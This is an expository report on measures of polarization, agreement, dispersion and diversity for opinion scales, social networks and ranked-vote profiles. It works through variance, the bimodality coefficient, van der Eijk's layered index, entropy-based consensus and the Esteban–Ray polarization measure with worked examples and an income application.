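# Measuring polarization and agreement on opinion scales, in networks and in ranked elections

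## What do polarization and agreement measures try to capture?

A polarization measure reduces a population's opinions to one number for how far people divide into opposing groups. An agreement measure gives a number for how far people hold the same view. Political scientists use these measures to compare countries or to follow one country over time. Economists apply them to incomes, and physicists and computer scientists apply them to simulated societies and online platforms. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, use them to describe elections and to help judge whether votes from one setting resemble votes from another.

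*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of "polarization" just for opinions on a single line, including the gap between the two most extreme people, the number of groups, and how equal the groups are in size. For any two of these senses, one can construct a case in which one rises while the other stays the same or falls. So whether one society is more polarized than another often depends on which sense is meant. It also depends on what information about people's opinions is available.

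### Three kinds of data

The simplest data are positions on a scale. The European Social Survey asks people to place their view of European unification on a scale from 0 (it has already gone too far) to 10 (it should go further). Suppose that out of ten people, three choose 2, three choose 5 and four choose 9. Dividing by ten converts these answers to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The opinion distribution is the share of people at each point, here 30%, 30% and 40%. Measures for this kind of data use only this distribution.

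Network data also record ties between people, such as friendships. Suppose Ann and Ben hold opinion 0, and Cara and Dev hold opinion 1. Their friendships might form the chain Ann–Ben–Cara–Dev, in which only one friendship joins people with different opinions, or the chain Ann–Cara–Ben–Dev, in which all three do. The opinion distribution is the same in both. A survey of the field, *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), gives a polarization formula that distinguishes the two chains. It adds up the differences in opinion between people with a tie, counting each pair twice, and divides by the square of the number of people. The first chain scores 2/16, or 0.125, and the second 6/16, or 0.375. Many people would call the first chain more divided, since most of its friendships are between people who agree, yet it gets the lower score. Using network data therefore raises a further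 dispute about how ties should affect a polarization score.

Elections often supply rankings instead. Each voter orders the same candidates from most to least preferred, and the list of all these rankings is a profile. Huremović and Ozkes (2020), in *Polarization in Networks*, use a profile of 11 voters and three candidates, a, b and c, which will serve as a running example:

| Number of voters | Ranking, from most to least preferred |
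|---|---|
| 2 | a b c |
| 3 | b a c |
| 2 | c a b |
| 4 | c b a |

The candidates could equally be policies, such as remaining in the European Union, a soft Brexit and a hard Brexit. The profile records how each voter compares the candidates, not a numerical position such as 0.3. Five voters put c last, six put c first, and nobody puts c in the middle. The split between a and b is less even, with seven voters preferring b and four preferring a. Whether the electorate is polarized or merely in disagreement depends on which notion a measure is meant to capture.

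### Five notions that often get mixed up

**Agreement** means that people hold the same view, or nearly, but different ways of measuring it can rank the same populations differently. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of models of opinion change, compares two populations choosing among −1, 0 and +1. In the first, 85% choose −1 and 15% choose +1. In the second, 80% choose the neutral 0 and 10% choose each of the other two options. The first population has more agreement if we measure the size of the largest group, but the second has more if we measure how far apart people's opinions are. The standard deviation is about 0.71 in the first and 0.45 in the second.

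That second approach measures **dispersion**, which is how far opinions lie from one another or from a centre, whether or not they form groups. The standard deviation is one measure of it, and the average distance between two randomly chosen people is another. Many studies of polarization actually measure dispersion. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, placed 2.13 million survey respondents from 155 countries on five political scales and used the spread of a public's answers as the measure of its polarization. They note that wide variance shows that people disagree, but not that a country's politics is organized around the disagreement.

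**Polarization**, in the narrower sense that most of the measures below try to make exact, requires a few large groups, two in the extreme case, whose members are similar to each other and far from the members of other groups. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two opposing camps with few people in between. A population can have high dispersion without such groups, for example when people hold positions all along the scale. It can also have two tight, separate groups and fairly low dispersion, if both groups are near the centre.

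**Diversity** is the presence of many different opinions without a few dominant camps. People probably confuse it with polarization because both go with low agreement. But if everyone in a varied population moved into one of two camps, polarization would rise and most of the diversity would disappear. Bramson and colleagues distinguish nine senses of polarization, and in one of them, coverage, people are more polarized the less of the opinion scale they occupy.

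**Fragmentation** means several clear camps, with agreement inside each. One way to count camps while allowing for their size, taken from the study of party systems, is to divide 1 by the sum of the camps' squared population shares. Three equal camps give 3, and the ten survey respondents above, with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, give about 2.9. Researchers disagree about whether fragmentation increases polarization. Some consider a society more polarized the more groups it breaks into, while others define polarization as a split into two poles and so consider a society less polarized when it has extra groups. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) take the two-pole view in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, which deals with votes that only approve or disapprove of each candidate. They concede that three or four opposed groups could also count as maximal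 polarization, and leave a measure of that kind to future work.

Researchers studying rankings mixed these notions the most, giving a single quantity several names. The agreement index is the average, over all pairs of candidates, of the gap between the shares of voters who prefer each candidate. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz interpreted it in 2013 as the cohesiveness of the voters. Hashemi and Endriss (2014) studied one minus the index as a measure of diversity, and Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015) treated that same quantity as polarization. Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) rejected both the diversity and polarization readings and called the quantity disagreement. The loose usage continues in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (2025), which describes an index of this general kind as reflecting diversity, polarisation or disagreement, without choosing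 one.

### Three test cases

A quick way to find out what a measure tracks is to try it on populations whose character nobody disputes. There are three such cases for both scales and rankings, and this report tests every measure discussed below on them.

| Test case | On a scale from 0 to 1 | Six voters ranking a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Everyone holds the same opinion, at any point | All six rank a b c |
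| Two camps | Half the people at 0, half at 1 | Three rank a b c, three rank c b a |
| Evenly spread | Every opinion equally common | One voter for each of the six possible rankings |

An agreement measure should be highest for consensus, while a diversity measure should single out an even spread and a polarization measure two camps. Starnini and colleagues report that, on scales, most researchers accept consensus as minimal polarization and two equal camps at opposite ends as maximal. They find no accepted order for the cases in between, although an even spread is a sensible reference point. The political scientist Cees van der Eijk based his 2001 measure for rating scales on all three cases. It gives 1 for consensus, 0 for an even spread and −1 for two camps, according to Ruedin's *agreement {agrmt}*, the manual page for a software version.

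For rankings, the cases go back to *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021), which calls them identity, antagonism and uniformity. The paper adds a fourth, stratification, where the candidates rather than the voters fall into two halves. A scale has only one pair of opposite ends, but every ranking has an opposite, its reverse, so even three candidates allow three different two-camp profiles. Also unlike on a scale, an exactly even spread can require a lot of voters, at least one for each possible ranking. Three candidates have 6 possible rankings, but eight have 40,320, which is more voters than most experiments can use. *Map of Elections* (2024) therefore approximates uniformity by drawing each vote at random, with every ranking equally likely.

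### How far apart are two rankings?

On a scale, the distance between two people is the difference between their numbers. For rankings, the usual measure is swap distance, which is the number of candidate pairs that two rankings order differently. It is also called Kendall tau distance or Kemeny distance, after John Kemeny, who defined a distance of this kind in 1959.

The rankings a b c and c a b both put a above b, so that pair adds nothing to the distance between them. They disagree about a and c, and about b and c, so the distance is 2. This is also the smallest number of exchanges of neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other. Starting from a b c, exchanging b and c gives a c b, and exchanging a and c then gives c a b. One exchange would not be enough, because each exchange of neighbours changes the order of exactly one pair.

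With three candidates there are three pairs, so distances run from 0 to 3. Drawing a line between any two rankings that are one exchange apart produces a hexagon. The numbers in brackets show where the 11 voters stand:

```
              a b c (2)
             /         \
     a c b (0)         b a c (3)
         |                 |
     c a b (2)         b c a (0)
             \         /
              c b a (4)
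```

The swap distance between two rankings is the number of sides along the shorter route between them. Opposite corners are reversals of each other, at distance 3. The five voters who put c last occupy two neighbouring corners at the upper right, and the six who put c first occupy two neighbouring corners at the lower left, with an empty corner between the blocs on either side. The blocs look much like two camps, but they fall short of the pure case because voters within each bloc disagree and the blocs' largest groups, b a c and c b a, are only 2 apart.

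The complete rankings form a hexagon only when there are three candidates. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) describes the general case, in which each complete ranking has one fewer neighbour than there are candidates. With four candidates, there are 24 rankings, each with three neighbours, and the maximum distance is 6. Walking distance equals swap distance for any number of candidates.

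### Two meanings of "network"

The hexagon and the chain of friendships between Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev are both networks, but their points and lines represent different things. In the chain, points are people and lines are social ties. In the hexagon, points are positions someone could hold, and lines connect positions that are close. People are represented in the hexagon only by numbers attached to its corners.

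Huremović and Ozkes illustrate both kinds of graph with a parliament of eight representatives voting on three bills. Their graph of positions is a cube, with a corner for each of the eight possible voting records, from rejecting everything to approving everything, and a line between any two records that differ on only one bill. Three representatives who approve only the first bill share a corner, the other five are spread over four more corners, and three corners are empty. For graphs of people, they offer several options. One joins any two representatives who have sponsored a bill together, which is information that the votes do not contain. Another is based only on the votes and joins representatives by how often they vote differently.

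For rankings, this difference determines which measures can be used. A profile lists ballots but does not record which voters are friends, talk to each other or influence each other, so the formula that distinguished the two friendship chains cannot be applied. The same is true of work such as *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021), which follows opinions on a social graph and finds that several group-based measures settle at values that depend on the graph. Linking voters with similar ballots would create a network, but it would add no information beyond the ballots. The graph of possible rankings, by contrast, can be built for any list of candidates before anyone votes, and a measure that needs only a distance between positions can use it. For opinions generally, Bramson and colleagues similarly do not count a lack of contact between groups as opinion polarization,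 because it is not a feature of how opinions are distributed, although it may produce polarized opinions or result from them.

The question of what can carry over from one field to another comes from a short remark in the 2023 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues, which proposes polarization and diversity indices for rankings, based on swap distances to a few well-chosen central rankings. They judge the literature on measures for scales and networks to be technically quite different from their own setting, and add that "finding meta connections could be very inspiring". Their examples of work on networks include studies of opinions on social graphs and the paper by Huremović and Ozkes, whose networks can be graphs of positions and whose examples include ranked votes. At least part of the literature they mention is therefore closer to theirs than they suggest. Each of the other measures has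 to be checked separately to see whether it can also be applied to rankings and, if not, what prevents it.

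## Why is spread on an opinion scale not the same as polarization?

Researchers who want a single number for how divided a public is most often take the variance of its opinions. Write pᵢ for the share of people who hold opinion xᵢ, and m for the average opinion. Then

variance = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − m)²

In the two-camp case on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone is 1/2 away from the average, so the variance is 1/4. In the evenly spread case it is 1/12, and under consensus it is 0. A close relative is the mean pairwise difference, the average distance between two people picked at random:

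mean difference = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Two people picked at random from the two-camp case have a 1/2 chance of coming from opposite camps, which are 1 apart, so the mean difference between their opinions is 1/2. The mean difference is 1/3 for an even spread and again 0 for consensus.

Both measures therefore put the three test cases in the expected order, with the two camps ranked highest, but they can fail when opinions are less extreme. If everyone below the midpoint in the evenly spread case moves to 0.25 and everyone above it moves to 0.75, the population splits into two camps with nobody between them. Yet the variance falls from 1/12 to 1/16 and the mean difference from 1/3 to 1/4.

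This happens because variance is the sum of two parts. The distance between the averages of the two halves contributes 1/16 both before and after the move, while the spread inside each half contributes 1/48 before and nothing after. When the members of a camp become more alike, polarization in the narrower sense should rise, but variance falls.

*How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* compares two groups of six people on a scale from −1 to 1. The first group holds the opinions −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, while the second has three people at −0.5 and three at 0.5. Only the second group has two clear camps, but the first has the larger variance (0.47 against 0.25) and the larger mean difference (0.78 against 0.5). The paper's own variance figures, 2.8 and 1.5, are sums of squared deviations, which the formula above divides by six.

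### Looking for two peaks

The paper's alternative for this example is Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which depends on the shape of a distribution and ignores its width:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures lopsidedness. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations, divided by the square of the variance. It is large when a few people are much further from the mean than the rest, and it reaches its minimum of 1 when everyone is equally far from the mean, as in the two-camp case. Skewness is 0 in that case, so the coefficient is 1. For an even spread, the kurtosis is 1.8, so the coefficient is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. The coefficient is undefined for consensus, because the formula divides by the variance, which is zero. The two groups of six score 0.58 and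 1, so the group with the larger variance has the lower coefficient.

The measure ignores width by design. The paper argues that group structure depends on how far apart the camps are relative to the differences inside them, so multiplying every opinion by the same number should not change the score. Ignoring width also lets the measure rise in simulated networks where opinions are converging. The drawback is that camps at 0.49 and 0.51 score 1, the same as camps at 0 and 1. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, object to kurtosis on these grounds. If half a population strongly disagrees with a statement, kurtosis is the same whether the other half is neutral or strongly agrees, though conflict seems much more likely in the second case.

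When there are exactly two opinions, the coefficient also doesn't depend on how many people hold each one. With 99% of people at 0 and 1% at 1, kurtosis is very high, but squared skewness rises with it, so the ratio is still exactly 1, the maximum score, even though the population is nearly unanimous.

Skew causes errors in less artificial cases too. Suppose that 70% of people choose the first of five answers, and 15%, 8%, 4% and 3% choose the others in order. This distribution has one peak and a tail, but its coefficient is 0.79, well above the 0.59 for an even spread over five answers. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) added a second peak to a similar example. The coefficient fell because the new peak made the distribution less lopsided.

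There is also no agreed threshold for the bimodality coefficient. Pfister and colleagues describe the usual practice of calling a distribution bimodal above 5/9, the value for an even spread. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* counts opinions as polarized above 1/3, the value for a bell curve. A population scoring 0.45 would therefore count as polarized under the 1/3 threshold but not as bimodal under the 5/9 threshold.

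The formula also has different versions. The original, from a 1990 software manual, corrects skewness and kurtosis for sample size. The correction hardly matters in large samples, but it lowers the scores of the two groups of six to 0.20 and 0.34, both below 5/9. Pfister and colleagues recommend running Hartigan's dip test, a significance test for departures from a single peak, alongside the coefficient, and inspecting the distribution when the two disagree.

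### Ordered answers without known distances

So far, we have treated opinions as numbers, but many surveys offer ordered answers such as "strongly disagree", "disagree", "neutral", "agree" and "strongly agree". Nobody knows whether the step from "neutral" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Researchers commonly number the answers 1 to 5 and compute a mean and variance anyway. Lin (2018), in *Numerical Analysis of Consensus Measures within Groups*, calls this inappropriate for such data.

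The maximum variance also depends on the average answer, because the scale has fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to n, the variance can be at most (m − 1)(n − m), where m is the average. With five answers, the limit is 4 if the average is 3, but 1.75 if the average is 1.5. When most answers are near one end of the scale, a few people can also account for most of the variance. If 98% choose 1 and 2% choose 2, the variance is about 0.02. If that 2% choose 5 instead, it is about 0.31, sixteen times as much.

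One proposed remedy, which Lin attributes to Akiyama and colleagues, is to compare the variance with the largest variance possible for the same average. But a population with 98% at 1 and 2% at 5 then gets a consensus score of 0, because its variance is the largest possible for its average.

### Van der Eijk's layers

Van der Eijk's agreement index does not use the mean. It splits a distribution into layers simple enough to score directly and averages the scores. Ruedin (2023), in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, reproduces van der Eijk's example, in which 1,000 people place themselves on a seven-point scale. The numbers choosing each category, from 1 to 7, are 30, 40, 210, 130, 530, 50 and 10.

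The smallest number is 10, so the first layer consists of 10 people from every category, which empties category 7. The smallest number left is 20, in category 1, so the second layer consists of 20 people from each of the six categories that still have people. This repeats until nobody remains.

| Layer | People taken per category | Categories occupied | Share of population | Agreement in layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
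| 1 | 10 | 1 to 7 | 7% | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 to 6 | 12% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 to 6 | 5% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 to 6 | 4% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 80 | 3 to 5 | 24% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 80 | 3 and 5 | 16% | 0.47 |
| 7 | 320 | 5 | 32% | 1 |

Weighting each layer's score by its share of the population gives an agreement of 0.61.

Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, sets out the scoring rule. With K categories on the scale, S of them occupied in the layer, the score is

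agreement in layer = U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

The factor in brackets falls as the layer covers more categories. U measures single-peakedness, and it is 1 when the occupied categories are next to each other. If there is a gap, we go through every set of three categories in which exactly two are occupied. A set counts against single-peakedness if the empty category lies between the other two, and in favour if it lies to one side. With F sets in favour and G against,

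U = ((K − 2)F − (K − 1)G) / ((K − 2)(F + G))

In layer 6, categories 3 and 5 form four sets in favour (with categories 1, 2, 6 and 7) and one against (with category 4). So U is (5 × 4 − 6 × 1)/(5 × 5), or 0.56. Multiplying U by 5/6 gives 0.47.

This rule gives the index's values of 1, 0 and −1 on the test cases, each of which is a single layer. Consensus occupies one category, so both factors are 1. An even spread occupies all K categories, so the factor in brackets is 0. With two camps at the ends, every empty category lies between them, so U is −(K − 1)/(K − 2). The factor in brackets is (K − 2)/(K − 1), and the product is −1 for any number of categories. An older measure by Leik, based on cumulative shares, instead gives an even spread a score that depends on the number of categories and approaches 0.5 as that number grows.

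*What polarizes citizens?* (2024) applies van der Eijk's index to 817 attitude questions from a German online panel. Ruedin's software converts an agreement score A into a polarization score, (1 − A)/2, which runs from 0 for consensus to 1 for two camps.

Koudenburg and colleagues say this converted score reaches its maximum whenever a population splits equally between two non-neighbouring categories. Layer 6 is a counterexample. Only an equal split between the two end categories gives the maximum, so the index does respond to the distance between camps.

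The agreement measure calculates distance by counting categories, so the researcher has to know which categories respondents could choose. Suppose half the respondents choose category 1 and half choose category 3. On a three-point scale, that is complete polarization, with an agreement of −1. On a five-point scale where nobody chose 4 or 5, agreement is 0.17. Software that drops empty categories can therefore report −1 instead of 0.17. Ecker's program lets the user enter the true number of categories.

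### An entropy formula that respects order

Tastle and Wierman took a different route, starting from Shannon entropy. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how evenly people are distributed over categories and takes no account of the order of the categories. It is 1 for an equal split between "agree" and "strongly agree", and also 1 for an equal split between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, give this as the reason for replacing the share inside the logarithm with a term for distance from the mean:

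consensus = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − m|/d)

Here xᵢ is the number of the category, m is the mean and d is the width of the scale, which is 4 for answers numbered 1 to 5. If everyone agrees, every distance from the mean is 0 and so is every logarithm, so consensus is 1. If people split equally between the two ends, everyone is half the width of the scale from the mean. The logarithm of 1/2 is −1, so consensus is 0. Dissention is one minus consensus.

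The dissention score of an even spread depends on the number of categories. Documentation from Stan, a statistical software project, lists it as 0.5, but the formula gives 0.67 for three categories, 0.57 for five and 0.44 for a continuous scale. Comparing scores from questions with different numbers of answer options is therefore risky.

The measure was designed for ordered categories, but it needs a mean, and computing a mean from category numbers assumes equal spacing. In practice it behaves much like the measures it was meant to improve on. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) scored every way of distributing 100 people over five categories, treating mirror images as the same. Dissention and variance had a rank correlation of 0.916, so they put roughly 96% of pairs of distributions in the same order. Lin found an even closer match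 between the consensus formula and one based on average distance from the mean, using a similar set of 316,251 distributions.

### What the measures do with moderate camps

The table below applies all five measures to the same five-point scale. The variance and the mean difference use the codes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the answers. The fourth population is split equally between "disagree" and "agree", and the last is the lopsided distribution from above.

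| Percentage choosing each answer | Variance | Mean difference | Bimodality coefficient | Van der Eijk agreement | Tastle–Wierman consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Evenly spread: 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Two camps: 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Moderate camps: 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
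| Lopsided: 70, 15, 8, 4, 3 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The moderate camps score as more polarized than an even spread only on the bimodality coefficient. On the other four measures they score closer to consensus than an even spread does, even on van der Eijk's index, which tests for gaps. That index does clearly separate the moderate camps from the lopsided population, while the variances of the two populations are almost identical.

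All five measures also treat every step on the scale as equal, either through the numbers they assign to answers or by counting categories. Koudenburg and colleagues think this is wrong for opinions, because crossing the neutral point matters more than moving the same distance on one side of it. They compare two populations, with shares listed from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. In the first, the shares are 40, 11, 28, 19 and 2%, so the largest groups are strongly opposed and neutral. In the second, the shares are 7, 38, 8, 37 and 10%, so the largest groups are opposed and in favour. Koudenburg and colleagues expect people to see only the second population as polarized.

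With answers numbered 1 to 5, the first distribution has a slightly higher variance than the second, 1.52 against 1.43. Van der Eijk's index gives the intended order, with the second more polarized (agreement of 0.12, against 0.27 for the first), but only because of how the smaller groups are distributed. On this index, equal camps at 1 and 3 score the same as equal camps at 2 and 4. The objection also depends on the scale having a meaningful neutral point, which an agree–disagree question has and a scale of incomes does not.

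## How does the Esteban–Ray measure combine group size and distance?

*On the Measurement of Polarization*, published in 1994 by the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, proposes a measure that can rise when the members of each camp become more alike, even though variance falls. In their model, people feel **alienation** from others, which grows with the distance between their positions, and **identification** with those who share their own position, which grows with the number of such people. Esteban and Ray multiply the two to get what they call effective antagonism. Polarization is the sum of the effective antagonism that everyone feels towards everyone else.

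Of the ten survey respondents from earlier, 30% are at 0.2, 30% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.9. If identification equals the share of people in one's own group, the antagonism of someone at 0.9 toward someone at 0.2, who is 0.7 away, is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The antagonism in the other direction is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the group at 0.2 is smaller. The average antagonism over all ordered pairs of people is about 0.11.

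In general, if a share pᵢ of the population is at position yᵢ, then

P = K Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) pⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The product pᵢpⱼ counts the pairs of people, and the remaining factor, pᵢ^α, represents identification. The exponent α determines how much group size matters, and K is a positive constant that only sets the units. When α is 0, the identification factor equals 1 and P is the mean difference. Dividing this difference by twice the average income gives the Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality.

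In the Esteban–Ray measure, members of a larger group each feel more antagonism. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004) explain in *Polarization* that this is because they are interested in organized unrest, such as strikes and revolts, which requires a sense of group identity. They acknowledge the objection from the theory of collective action that small groups are sometimes better at getting what they want. They reply that in an earlier model of conflict over public goods, larger groups were more effective overall even though each member did less.

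With K = 1, the previous section's five populations on a five-point scale have the following scores. Scores shrink as α rises, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Percentage choosing each answer | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spread: 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Two camps: 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
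| Moderate camps: 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.082 |
| Lopsided: 70, 15, 8, 4, 3 | 0.22 | 0.077 | 0.057 |

The moderate camps score higher than the even spread when α is above about 0.51. The bimodality coefficient also ranks them in that order, but unlike the Esteban–Ray measure, it doesn't distinguish moderate camps from camps at the two ends. When α is 1.6, however, the lopsided population also scores higher than the even spread, although 70% of its members agree, because a high α gives a lot of weight to any large group, even if there is no other group of similar size.

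### The requirements behind the formula

Esteban and Ray derived this formula from properties that a polarization measure should have. One property concerns population size. The other three, which they call axioms, each describe a change to a population of three groups that should make it more polarized. The examples below use numbers of people instead of shares, with K = 1. When α = 1, each pair of groups contributes the product of their sizes, times the sum of their sizes, times the distance between them.

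**Condition H (population scaling)** requires that if one population is at least as polarized as another, it remains so when both grow by the same factor. This rules out most ways of making identification depend on group size. Suppose identification were 1 plus the size of one's group. Three people at 0, 8 and 16 would score 128, and four people split equally between 0 and 5 would score 120. Doubling every group would change the scores to 768 and 800, reversing the order. If identification is instead group size raised to the power α, doubling every group multiplies all scores by the same number (8 when α = 1), so the order stays the same.

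**Merging two small groups (Axiom 1).** Suppose two equal small groups are close to each other and far from one large group. Polarization must rise if the small groups merge at their midpoint. With four people at 0, one at 9 and one at 11, P is 404, and it rises to 480 when the last two move to 10. The mean difference (α = 0) violates this axiom. It falls from 164 to 160 because the merger removes the distance between the two people and leaves their total distance from the large group unchanged.

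**Moving the middle group (Axiom 2).** If the two end groups differ in size and the middle group is nearer to the smaller one, polarization must rise when the middle group moves still closer to that smaller group. Take eleven people at 0, one at 6 and ten at 10. If the person at 6 moves to 8, their antagonism with the eleven rises by 264 and their antagonism with the ten falls by 220, so P rises by 44.

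**Emptying the middle (Axiom 3).** Suppose two equal groups are at the ends and a third is exactly halfway between them. Polarization must rise if equal numbers of people move from the middle to each end. With one person at 0, four at 5 and one at 10, P is 220. If one person moves from the middle to each end, every group has two people, and P rises to 320. This axiom limits how large α can be. With α = 2, P would fall from 700 to 640, because breaking up the group of four would remove more antagonism than the larger end groups would add.

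Esteban and Ray's theorem states that a measure that adds up antagonism in this way meets all four requirements exactly when it has the formula above, with α greater than 0 and no more than about 1.6. But *A characterization of the Esteban–Ray polarization measures* (Kawada, Nakamura and Sunada, 2018) gives a counterexample to the theorem and repairs it by strengthening Axiom 1. In the stronger version, the two small groups can be anywhere within some small distance of a given point, and merging them must raise polarization whenever they are small enough compared with the large group.

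The theorem allows any α within its range, and many empirical papers use 1. Another way to choose between measures is to ask experts which populations look more polarized, as Koudenburg and colleagues did for their index.

### From separate groups to a smooth distribution

The 1994 formula puts people in the same group only if they hold exactly the same position, so tiny differences can change the score a lot. Two equal camps at 0 and 1 score 0.25 when α = 1. If half of each camp moves inwards by 0.01, there are four groups of 25% and the score drops to 0.12, although the population is still divided in much the same way. An even spread scores 0.08 with five possible answers but 0.003 with 101. Duclos and colleagues acknowledge this discontinuity and add that the formula is of little use for many interesting problems, because somebody first has to sort the population into groups.

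Their solution is to describe the population by a density f, a curve whose height at each position shows how crowded that position is. The area under the curve between two positions is the share of people there. Identification is the height of the curve at one's own position, raised to the power α, and the sums become integrals:

P = ∫∫ f(x)^(1+α) f(y) |y − x| dy dx

This formula comes from a new set of axioms about "basic densities", which are symmetric curves with a single peak and a limited width. A squeeze moves everyone in such a group towards the group's average by the same proportion. If it halves everyone's distance from the average, the curve becomes half as wide and twice as high. The axioms are:

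- If the whole population is one basic density, squeezing it cannot raise polarization.
- If a symmetric population consists of three separate basic densities of the same shape, squeezing the two outer ones cannot lower polarization.
- If a symmetric population consists of four, moving the two middle ones outwards must raise polarization.
- Changing the size of two populations by the same factor cannot reverse their order.

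Duclos and colleagues prove that a measure of this kind satisfies all four axioms exactly when it has the formula above, up to a constant factor, with α between 0.25 and 1.

Both limits on α come from squeezes. If a squeeze makes a single group 1% narrower, distances fall by 1% and identification rises by about α%, so polarization does not rise as long as α is at most 1. The lower limit comes from squeezing two equal, flat-topped groups that almost touch, with hardly anyone between them. Half of all pairs of people are in the same group, where the average distance is a third of the group's width, and half are in different groups, where the average distance is the full width. Making both groups 1% narrower reduces the average distance within groups but not between them. Distances within groups make up a quarter of the total, so the overall average distance falls by 0.25%. Identification again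 rises by about α%, so polarization does not fall as long as α is at least 0.25.

The axioms also explain why the formula uses distance itself rather than its square or square root. Squeezing the outer groups has the required effect on polarization in every population only if alienation never grows faster as distance increases, and moving the middle groups outwards does so only if alienation never grows more slowly. Both conditions hold only when alienation is proportional to distance.

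A population spread evenly from 0 to 1 scores 1/3 for every α. Suppose each half then gathers around its own average, at 0.25 or 0.75, until it occupies a tenth of its original width. Variance falls, but with α = 0.5 polarization rises from 0.33 to 0.82. The score rises without limit as the camps get narrower, so it has no finite value for two camps at exactly 0 and 1.

When α = 1, the upper end of its range, the measure ignores the width of a distribution, as the bimodality coefficient does. Its score may therefore not fall as opinions converge. If the evenly spread population gathers around 0.5 until it occupies a tenth of the scale, the score falls to 0.11 with α = 0.5. With α = 1 it stays at 0.33, however narrow the population becomes. Duclos and colleagues do not think a satisfactory measure must ignore width, so they prefer to keep a range of values for α.

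### Inequality and polarization in 21 countries

To estimate P from a sample, Duclos and colleagues calculate each person's average distance from everyone else and the density at that person's income. They estimate the density by smoothing the data, replacing each observation with a narrow bell curve and adding the curves together. They then multiply the average distance by the density raised to the power α, and average the results over the sample. The width of the bell curves affects the estimate. For distributions close to a normal curve, a rule of thumb sets the width at about 4% of the standard deviation when the sample has 10,000 people and α is 0.5. The method also yields standard errors, so researchers can check whether a difference between two countries could be due to chance.

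Duclos and colleagues applied it to after-tax household incomes, adjusted for household size, from the Luxembourg Income Study. The data cover 21 countries in two periods, 1989–1992 and 1994–1997. They divided incomes by each country's average so that a country's overall wealth would not affect its score. About 90% of the comparisons between countries were statistically significant. The table shows where six of the countries ranked in the earlier period, from 1 for the lowest score to 21 for the highest.

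| Country | Gini (α = 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Finland | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 15 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| United States | 19 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| Mexico | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

With α = 0.25, polarization ranks countries almost the same way as inequality. With α = 1, the correlation between the two falls to 0.68. Some countries, including Mexico and Russia, score high on both whatever the value of α.

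To explain the differences, Duclos and colleagues write polarization as the product of three terms: average alienation, average identification, and a correction for how the two vary together. Average alienation was almost the same in the UK and the US, with Gini indices of 0.338 and 0.339. But British incomes peaked clearly at 40% of the average, while the American distribution was very flat between 25% and 125%. With α = 1, average identification was therefore higher in the UK, at 0.61 against 0.54. The correction term was slightly higher for the US, but the UK still had the higher polarization score, 0.172 against 0.155.

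These results show that the measure differs from the Gini index in practice, but they are less informative about whether it detects opposing camps. Duclos and colleagues note that their data did not allow them to study distributions with more than one peak. The Czech Republic climbed the ranking because its incomes were tightly concentrated, not because they formed two groups. With α = 1 it scored 0.158, slightly above the US, though the gap could be sampling error. Few people would call a country with a single income peak and the lowest inequality in the sample as polarized as the US.

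### What changes when people are indivisible?

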